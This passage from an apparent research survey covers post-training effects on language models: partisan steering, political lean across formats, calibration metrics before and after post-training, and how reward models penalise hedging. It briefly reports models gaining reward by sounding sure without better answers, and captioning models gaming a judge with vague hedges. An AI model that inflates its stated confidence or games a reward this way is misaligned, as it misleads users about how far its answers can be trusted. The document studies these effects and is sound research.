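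Steering adds a fixed direction to a hidden state, which changes its partisan score by a fixed amount in any model. Tam's finding that the score moved equally in both versions therefore doesn't support the inference that the post-trained model's representations still respond. Only the text is informative, and it did change a little. Under the progressive feature, the post-trained model wrote that DEI programs address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups. It didn't mention these barriers under the anti-Biden feature.

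The companion paper's results are stronger evidence against a cut connection. Tam steered the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts. When steered left, the model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective". When steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the quotation to a real Republican congressman, though Tam couldn't trace it to him. *The Neutral Mask* cites these results as proof that the partisan structure survives post-training, but they also show that the structure can still change the text.

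*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable result from a different method. Altering 256 of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, moved the model's average position on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction for all 11 prompt wordings.

Steering also gives inconsistent results. When Tam steered the post-trained model to the right on repealing Obamacare, it still opposed repeal, this time citing medical associations. When Tam instead removed the partisan direction, some replies became neutral and others still leaned to one side. The direction probably captures only part of how the model represents politics.

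These experiments show that post-training did not completely erase the model's information about party, which can still influence its writing. The same push changed the base model's text far more, which suggests that post-training made the model less sensitive to individual partisan features, but "disconnected" is too strong a word for this. All of Tam's evidence comes from one small model, and other developers' post-training may work differently.

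### News articles, essays and summaries

Tam's prompts are short and mostly name familiar controversies. Longer writing tasks give a model more opportunities to show political bias through its choice of facts and emphasis. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, took 2,100 articles by journalists on subjects from politics and guns to sport. They had nine models each write three new articles from each of the journalists' summaries, one left-wing, one right-wing and one with no political instruction, for a total of 56,700 articles.

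To score an article, they used classifiers to estimate the probability that it was right-wing and subtracted the probability that it was left-wing. They then subtracted the score of the human article on the same story:

shift = (P(right) − P(left)) for the generated article − (P(right) − P(left)) for the human article.

If the classifiers have a constant bias, the second subtraction removes much of it. Trhlik and Stenetorp also averaged two classifiers that erred in opposite directions and repeated the analysis with language models as judges.

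The base models stayed near the centre, with a slight left tilt, and only post-trained models shifted clearly to the left. Among the three matched pairs, the post-trained versions of Mistral and Llama 2 wrote noticeably left-leaning articles, but the post-trained Gemma stayed roughly neutral even when the prompt asked for a partisan article. When asked for right-wing news, most post-trained models wrote articles that were only centrist.

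The base models may be less neutral than they appear. They didn't respond consistently to requests for left-wing or right-wing articles, so they may have been poor at following the prompt. Their prompts were also worded differently from those given to the post-trained models. Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that post-trained models copy the style of their training examples, and a classifier trained on human journalism may label that style as political.

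The closest thing to a replication is the 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues, which found the same shift to the left in mostly free answers to survey statements. Neither study includes recent models.

More recent work on free text has focused on post-trained models. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them to summarise news articles from a given political angle, and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the results. Gemini labelled 88.8% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries as left-wing, but only 60.5% of its right-wing summaries as right-wing. Across models, most of the summaries that missed their intended angle were labelled centrist. Judging by this one model's labels, the difficulty with right-wing writing that Trhlik and Stenetorp observed persists in newer models.

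*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It combines 212 political issues with 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", all drawn from real conversations with chatbots. For the main experiments, the researchers used 1,000 of the requests, sampled five replies to each prompt and had a language model classify the stance of each reply.

Their eight models included the same post-trained Llama 3.1 8B that Tam studied. With neutral wording, at least half of its replies shared one stance on 156 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 55 issues, positive on 57 and negative on 43, and on one issue the model mostly refused. Some of the negative stances are uncontroversial, because the list includes murder and fascism. But Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and on 17 of them every model was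 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 (full opposition) to +1 (full support), the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 away from Republicans.

Results vary more on other tasks. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, and Grok showed no significant lean. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that, in summaries of a balanced set of news articles, the smaller Qwen 2.5 models leaned left but Llama 3 leaned moderately right. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT's summaries leaned slightly left and Gemini's leaned right. A summary has to follow its source, so it reveals less about what a model would write unprompted. These studies also measured lean in different ways.

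### Is the left lean a product of the format?

Tam argues that the left lean in earlier studies may be "an artifact of format constraints". On this view, a model that would normally present both sides has to pick one, and its picks happen to match the answers that the questionnaire counts as progressive. The opposing view is that forced choice reveals a default position that doesn't show when the model writes a balanced answer.

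A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of result can coexist. Let n be the share of free replies that take no side, and q the share of the remaining replies that lean left. The net lean in free text is then

(1 − n)(2q − 1),

where 0 means no lean and 1 means that every reply leans left. A forced choice removes the neutral replies, so n becomes 0. Suppose that a model takes no side in 90% of its replies and leans left in 80% of the rest. Its net lean would be 0.06 in free text and 0.6 on a questionnaire. Post-training could raise both n and q, making a model more balanced in prose and more left-leaning when it has to choose. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, was enough on its own to make neutral answers more common in the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues.

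Answers from models that were not forced to choose an option support part of Tam's argument. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten post-trained models the propositions of the Political Compass Test without telling them they had to pick an option. All ten often failed to pick one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63% argued for both sides, 22% for one side, and 6% were refusals.

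The format can also change which side a model takes, and the formula doesn't account for this. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or similar text with a clear stance, the majority answer changed on 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, always from agreement to disagreement. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes moved the answer to the right. Multiple choice had apparently made the models more likely to agree with propositions, and some of that agreement counted as left-wing.

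Newer models still respond differently to multiple-choice and free-text questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in seven open-weight models on topics such as immigration and climate policy. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same political side in 70.6% of cases. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the model's political side in 24.0% of multiple-choice comparisons but only 9.8% of free-text ones, although the 9.8% figure depended on which language model judged the text.

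Osman and colleagues found even less agreement when they had the post-trained Gemma 3 12B write replies to politicians' posts. They looked at 1,460 cases in which the model's multiple-choice answers were already consistent. The multiple-choice answer, a direct reply and a comment on the post all expressed the same stance in only 48.9% of these cases. Some of the differences came from cautious wording or from replies that missed the politician's main point, rather than from a change of side.

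Format therefore affects the size of the lean and, on many questions, its direction. It can't explain the whole lean, because the *IssueBench* models favoured Democratic positions in essays and blog posts that didn't require them to take a side. Tam's neutral replies may differ from the partisan ones in *IssueBench* mainly because they cover different subjects. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, which behaved much like the other models, was usually neutral on the ethics of abortion but wrote favourably about reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language. Post-training may teach a model to present both sides of the most recognisable controversies while leaving a lean on issues it treats as less contested.

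The evidence that post-training causes the lean is weaker for free text than for questionnaires, because the free-text results come from a few older matched pairs of models. Running *IssueBench* on the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same prompt format, would provide much of the missing evidence.

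## Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers can check a model's confidence against correct answers, which they can't do for its political lean. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Base models are usually close to calibrated on factual questions. Post-trained models get more questions right but are usually overconfident.

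Researchers measure a model's confidence in different ways. When the answer is a single letter, they can read that letter's probability from the model's output. They can also ask a question many times and count how often each answer comes up, or ask the model to state a percentage. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, so it matters which one a study used.

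### ECE, the Brier score and ranking

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four of them right, and it gives the other five with 70% confidence and gets two right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so

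ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the same ten answers it is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.25.

Lower is better for both. Neither measures directly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That is the job of the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence says nothing about which answers are right. Keeping the ten answers the same and changing only the confidence gives these results:

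| Confidence in the two groups of answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The model in the first row is overconfident, but it gives higher confidence to the group with higher accuracy, so lowering the numbers is enough to correct its calibration. In the last row, the ECE is perfect because 60% happens to be the overall accuracy, but the confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. A rise in ECE after post-training could therefore mean that the model's confidence is on the wrong scale, or that the model has lost the information about which answers are doubtful.

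### Six matched pairs

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison. It tests six matched pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and uses the probability of the answer letter as the confidence. It runs each post-trained model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the chat format. This design can rule out an effect of the format, which Tam's comparison of internal scores couldn't do.

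| Model | Accuracy with the plain prompt, base → post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
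| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 68.1% → 71.8% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the changed weights and would remain without the chat format. The average Brier score also rose, from 0.15 to 0.22 with the plain prompt, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence.

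The small Gemma is close to the worst case. In the chat format it got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, as a model would if it were almost certain of nearly every answer. Its Brier score was also 0.42. The paper describes scoring all four options, but a Brier score that high is only possible if the chosen answer alone counts. The calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed little. In each family the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one after post-training, but the families differ so much that the developer's recipe must matter as well.

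The gap remained when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models about their confidence. They showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked in three ways whether it was correct: with a true-or-false question (measuring the probability of "true"), with a percentage, and with a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On average, the post-trained models had a higher ECE than the base models on all three, with or without the chat format.

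### Confidence in a model's "own" answers

In the same experiment, models were more confident in a proposed answer when it appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if they had written it, than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. This bias raised their confidence by 16 percentage points on the true-or-false question, 18 on the percentage and 27 on the verbal scale.

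The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so the model would not have chosen at least three of them. Confidence in the four should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The total was between about 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they seemed to come from the model. The bias also appeared on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

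Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it was confident, since otherwise it would have written something else. They contrast this with sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answers. The effect may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the prompts for the percentage and the verbal scale also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

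Post-training gives the assistant's turn its meaning, but a weaker tendency for models to favor their own text may exist before it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, which had no markers to distinguish their own text from anyone else's. The models were worse at judging answers they had generated than options written by people, and they tended to rate their own samples as more plausible.

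### Why next-token training produces calibration

Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. When the answer is a single letter, the explanation is simple: pretraining penalises a model for giving the wrong probability to the next token, and the letter is the next token. Calibration on written answers is harder to explain, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and pretraining never groups them.

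In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on the meaning of answers, not their exact wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of trivia questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and the small ones did as well as the large ones.

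Their explanation starts from the training loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to the real text. Imagine a set of questions on which a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the text belongs to the model's favourite meaning, its average loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696.

If the model shifted probability away from every wording of its most probable answer until their total was 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.673, the lowest that any total gives. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no simple adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

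The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but proved only in a weaker form. The adjustment must also be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "a Paris-type answer" less likely, it must be able to predict, before the first word, how likely it is to give one. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen 2.5 base models to predict the models' spread of answers from the question alone. Where the add-on could learn to do this well, the base model was also better calibrated.

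This condition explains why even base models are miscalibrated when they reason step by step. Before working through a hard mathematics problem, a model can't predict which answer it will reach. The base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On the school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often led the others only modestly, so the measured confidence was too low. Reasoning can therefore improve accuracy while worsening calibration, even without post-training.

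Under this theory, a base model learns to match its training text, so its confidence matches the truth only where that text is mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect the argument for calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there, but they showed the model the answer options first. Format made a large difference in their tests. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", their largest model was biased against choosing it, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

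### How preference optimization sharpens a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument about easy improvements still applies to the text it trains on. Preference optimization uses a different objective. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to Paris and 40% to Lyon, and receives a reward for a correct answer. It would receive more reward on average by answering Paris every time than by answering Paris 60% of the time. The best policy is therefore to put all the probability on the more likely answer, which raises accuracy but destroys calibration.

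The usual objective includes a penalty that limits this. The model that balances the reward r against the penalty, whose strength is β, is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the reference model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. A reward model that captures this exactly scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 1, the odds of A against B become 2.3 times what they were in the reference model. With β = 0.1 they become about 4,800 times what they were. Training may stop well short of that point, but it pushes in that direction, and a modest majority among raters can become near certainty in the model. DPO has the same ideal solution.

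Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, use the term "preference collapse" for a model's tendency to favour the winning reply more strongly than the raters did. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right. Their four post-trained models, three trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mix of general, medical and science questions.

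Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose models with poor calibration, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. They excluded Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Meta's model was also trained with DPO, so DPO doesn't always cause severe miscalibration.

A third explanation concerns the confidence a model states. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Between two copies of a reply that differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the confident one, even when the test counts that reply as the worse one. A model trained on such rewards can therefore get higher rewards by sounding sure, without giving better answers.

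Leng and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They write that this worsened calibration, but their main table doesn't support that for Llama, whose ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost 1 both before and after training, which means that the model stated nearly full confidence both times and its ECE improved because it got better at mathematics.

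Another of their runs tests the explanation better, because some of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model's bias could affect directly. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE rose to 0.22, compared with 0.17 after ordinary PPO. Accuracy was 77.5%, so a model that always gave the highest confidence score would have an ECE of 0.225. Biased rewards can therefore drive stated confidence close to its maximum. They explain less about the letter probabilities in the six matched pairs, which don't depend on stated confidence.

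### Which stage does the damage?

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) first drew wide attention to the fact that post-training can worsen calibration. It reported that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kadavath and colleagues had found the same in 2022 in Anthropic models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

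Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) disagree about the cause in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They post-trained the original LLaMA 7B and measured ECE on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU. SFT caused most of the increase in calibration error, and reinforcement learning afterwards added no significant amount. The error increased more with Alpaca, a set of replies generated by an OpenAI model, than with the same number of examples from conversations written by volunteers. They suspect that the Alpaca examples are too similar to one another. The error also grew with each pass over the data.

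Their result for reinforcement learning is weaker than it sounds. To save computing power, they ran that stage with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In their SFT experiments, LoRA prevented most of the loss of calibration, and it may have done the same in the reinforcement learning stage. GPT-4 ranked the replies they used, so the experiment also provides little evidence about training on human rankings.

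Nakkiran and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with only SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated over meanings, while the SFT version was closer to the base model. The comparison covers only one model family, but it separates the effects of SFT and DPO, which the comparison of six matched pairs can't do.

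The two findings on SFT are compatible if calibration depends on the amount and variety of the training data. The theory predicts calibration only on text like the training text, and only while the model's loss on new examples can't easily be reduced. Several passes over a small, uniform set of replies can break both conditions. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new images has started to rise. SFT can therefore preserve calibration but doesn't guarantee it. There is no comparable reason to expect preference optimization to preserve it, whatever the data.

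### Repairs

The simplest repair is to change the temperature, a number T that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature above 1 makes them more even. If a model gives four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to about 68% and raises the others to about 11% each. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's most probable answer doesn't change.

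Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three tests. This was a quick experiment, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. In the four models Xiao and colleagues tested, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 42% to 60%.

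Other repairs go further, though each was tested on different models and questions, so the rows below don't rank them.

| Repair | Model and test | ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, mixed exam questions | 0.195 → 0.113 |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions (Xiao and colleagues) | Same model and test | 0.195 → 0.024 |
| Presenting the answer as the user's (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Average of six models, MMLU, verbal scale | 0.50 → 0.24 |
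| Reward adjusted for stated confidence (Leng and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.173 → 0.046 |
| Asking for four guesses with probabilities (Tian and colleagues) | ChatGPT, science questions | 0.256 → 0.065 |

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. This raised the Llama model's accuracy slightly and hardly changed its win rate on human-preference benchmarks. But the method's advantage over temperature scaling depends partly on the test questions resembling the training questions. On a science test left out of the training data, fine-tuning was clearly better than temperature scaling for two of the four models, about equal for the Llama model and worse for the fourth.

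Moving the answer into the user's message requires no training. On the verbal scale, it lowered the post-trained models' ECE below the base models' average of 0.34. On the true-or-false question, it closed only about half of the gap, leaving the post-trained models with an ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the base models.

Leng and colleagues changed the reward. Their program removes the stated confidence from a reply, scores the rest and compares this score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

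r = r̂ + w (r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1 and w is a constant. High confidence earns a bonus on a reply that scores above average and a penalty on one that scores below. The method needs no correct answers, but it relies on the reward model to recognise good replies.

### Rescaled or destroyed?

Temperature scaling adds no knowledge about any particular question, so if it alone repairs a model's calibration, post-training must have left the information about doubtful answers in place. Its success therefore suggests that much of the damage is to the scale of the model's confidence. The error that remains doesn't prove that information was lost, since a single temperature may be too crude to correct an uneven distortion. The bias towards "own" answers also suggests that the information survives. The model gave some wrong options a confidence near zero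 when they came from the user and as much as 60% when they seemed to be its own, so its weights still contained the means to reject them.

Measures of ranking are a more direct test, and their results are mixed. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy on the answers left after removing its least confident ones, a score that depends only on the order of the confidences. For Llama 2 70B, RLHF generally worsened this score too, so some information became harder to recover from the probabilities.

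On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. The two methods were about equally good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, scoring 0.94 and 0.95 respectively. On questions about common misconceptions, asking GPT-4 for its confidence also raised the ranking score, from 0.46 to 0.62, which suggests that its stated confidence reflected uncertainty that the sampled answers did not reveal.

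A repair can lower ECE without restoring the information that confidence scores carry about which answers are correct. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward cut the Llama model's ECE on CommonsenseQA by almost three quarters, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58, not far above chance. The model's stated confidence fell overall but was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The extent of the damage to current commercial models' calibration is mostly unknown. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine major releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Kadavath and colleagues left open whether heavier training causes damage that rescaling can't repair. That question matters more now because developers use far more reinforcement learning than Anthropic did in 2022.

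## Hedging and expressed confidence

People who use a chatbot don't see its probabilities, so they judge its confidence from its wording. "It's probably Lyon" sounds less confident than "It's Lyon". Post-training changes both the wording and the underlying probabilities, but not always in the same direction.

### Three kinds of cautious language

When a user asks for the date of an obscure treaty, a model may answer "probably 1648". This hedge helps the user if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. If asked whether to abolish the death penalty, the model may list the arguments and decline to take a side. That reply can be neutral even if every fact in it is certain. On a medical question, the model may add that it isn't a doctor. The topic triggers this stock disclaimer, whether or not the answer is right.

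Counting all three as "caution" can be misleading, because a reply that tells the user to see a doctor and then states the wrong dose without a hedge would count as cautious. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a test that counts hedges and disclaimers separately, on settled topics and on contested ones such as the health effects of seed oils.

Post-training can make factual hedges rarer and political balance and disclaimers more common because the incentives differ. If two replies give the same answer but one hedges, a rater who can't check the answer may take the hedge as a sign of a weaker reply. On a political question, a reply that takes a side will annoy raters on the other side, so a balanced reply is a safer way to get a good score, and the developer may also ask for balance. Disclaimers have little downside, and a model will copy them if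 the example replies on medical or legal questions contain them.

Only the first of these explanations has direct evidence. Osman and colleagues found more neutral answers after post-training in all three of their matched pairs, but they didn't test the cause. The explanation for disclaimers is plausible but has little evidence for or against it.

### From hedges to confident markers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on factual hedges. It tested nine post-trained models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 prompts. Only 5% of answers contained any wording about confidence when the prompt was an ordinary one, compared with 65% when the prompts asked for such wording.

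Across all the prompts except the ordinary one, 20% of answers contained a confident marker, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Hedged answers were right less often than answers with a confident marker (32% compared with 53%), but nearly half of the answers with a confident marker were wrong.

To find where the preference for confident markers began, Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one trained with human feedback. The base and SFT models used more hedges than confident markers, while the model trained with human feedback used more confident markers than hedges. The post-trained Llama 2 models also favoured confident markers, unlike their base versions.

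Only the GPT-3 series included a separate SFT model, so the case for attributing the effect to human feedback rather than SFT depends on that one series. Other SFT data might have a different effect. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, examined 10,000 examples from each of four public SFT datasets and found more markers of confidence than hedges in three of them. In most of the datasets, however, most markers were neutral or ambiguous.

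### The penalty on hedges

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in OpenAssistant's open reward model and the four preference datasets used to train it. They used the model to score short replies, worded in 30 ways, to questions about capital cities. Separately, they showed 25 people only the opening words of such replies and asked them whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

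| Wording | Average reward | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's…") | 4.03 | — | — | about 90% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's…") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% | nearly 90% |
| Hedged ("I think it's…") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% | about 10% |

The reward model strongly preferred plain statements to ones that expressed either confidence or uncertainty. This fits the models' behaviour. On an ordinary question, a model trained on these rewards gets the highest reward by not saying how confident it is. When the prompt demands that it say, expressing confidence lowers the reward less than hedging does.

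Raters did not favour added certainty either, since confident markers were about 8% rarer in the texts they preferred than in those they rejected. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. The shares alone are weak support for a special penalty on hedges, which were about 11% rarer in preferred texts, only slightly more than confident markers. The direct comparison, in which hedged texts won 8% less often than confident ones, is better evidence.

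The reward model seems to penalize hedging much more than the raters did. On the usual interpretation of reward scores, a gap of 2.68 points between confident and hedged wording predicts that raters would prefer the confident version about 94% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the capital-city replies differed only in wording, while the texts in the datasets also differed in many other ways.

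One of those differences is accuracy. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so raters may have rejected some of them for being wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to an otherwise identical answer. They argue that a good reward model r should rank the four combinations as follows:

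r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

All five reward models tested, including the one from OpenAssistant, preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The penalty on hedges therefore persists in newer reward models and doesn't depend on hedged answers being worse. It also fits the preference for high numerical confidence that Leng and colleagues found.

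The penalty on hedging is also fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found and removed the direction in each reward model's hidden states that separates hedged from plain answers. The reward models then preferred plain wording on questions they ranked correctly and hedged wording on those they got wrong. Their average score on a general reward-model test stayed at 70.1%.

Other training recipes set different incentives. The annotation guide in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) covers whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness, and gives credit for admitting uncertainty about the right detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalises excess hedging because a model can get a better score from the judge by making every claim vague. Each hedge beyond a quota multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so five excess hedges cut it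 by 39%. The penalty depends only on a count of words such as "perhaps" and "might", so it applies to excess hedges even when the image is unclear.

Readers treat a lack of hedging as confidence. In the table, people relied on plain statements about as often as on statements with "I'm certain", so a model that drops its hedges will seem surer even if it never adds phrases that express confidence.

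Zhou and colleagues also had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with feedback after each answer. One group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. That group made the right choice in 86% of the rounds where the wording was appropriate, compared with 97% for a group that saw no misleading wording. A third group, which saw five unnecessary hedges instead, recovered fully and reached 98% in the later rounds. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that overconfidence does more lasting damage to people's choices than excessive hedging.

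### Judging whether a hedge is warranted

A single hedged answer can't show whether the hedge was appropriate. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, therefore calculate how often a model is right across all the answers in which it uses a particular marker. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a chance of about 70%. The word understates the model's reliability if 95% of the answers containing it are right, and overstates it if 50% are.

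The 70% in this example is uncertain because people interpret hedging words differently. Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which "possible" corresponded to probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A hedge can therefore be roughly right or clearly wrong, but it is less precise than a percentage.

Researchers can also compare a hedge with the model's internal confidence, which they often estimate from repeated samples. The two standards can conflict. If a model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples but is right only half the time on such questions, "almost certainly" matches its internal confidence but still misleads the reader. The fault is in the model's calibration rather than its wording. Neither standard applies to a value question, such as whether the death penalty is just, because it has no answer key.

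People sometimes hedge out of politeness rather than doubt, especially with superiors, and models can reproduce this habit. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In roles with a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch, the models almost always expressed confidence or doubt. Most did so less often in a neutral setting. How well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy also varied widely between roles.

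### Worded confidence in current models

Newer models still hedge too little by default. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the ratings. This let them calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) of answers written in ordinary prose. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's ECE was 0.48 when they asked only the question and 0.34 when they also told it to hedge if unsure. The same instruction lowered Qwen3 235B's ECE from 0.30 to 0.19.

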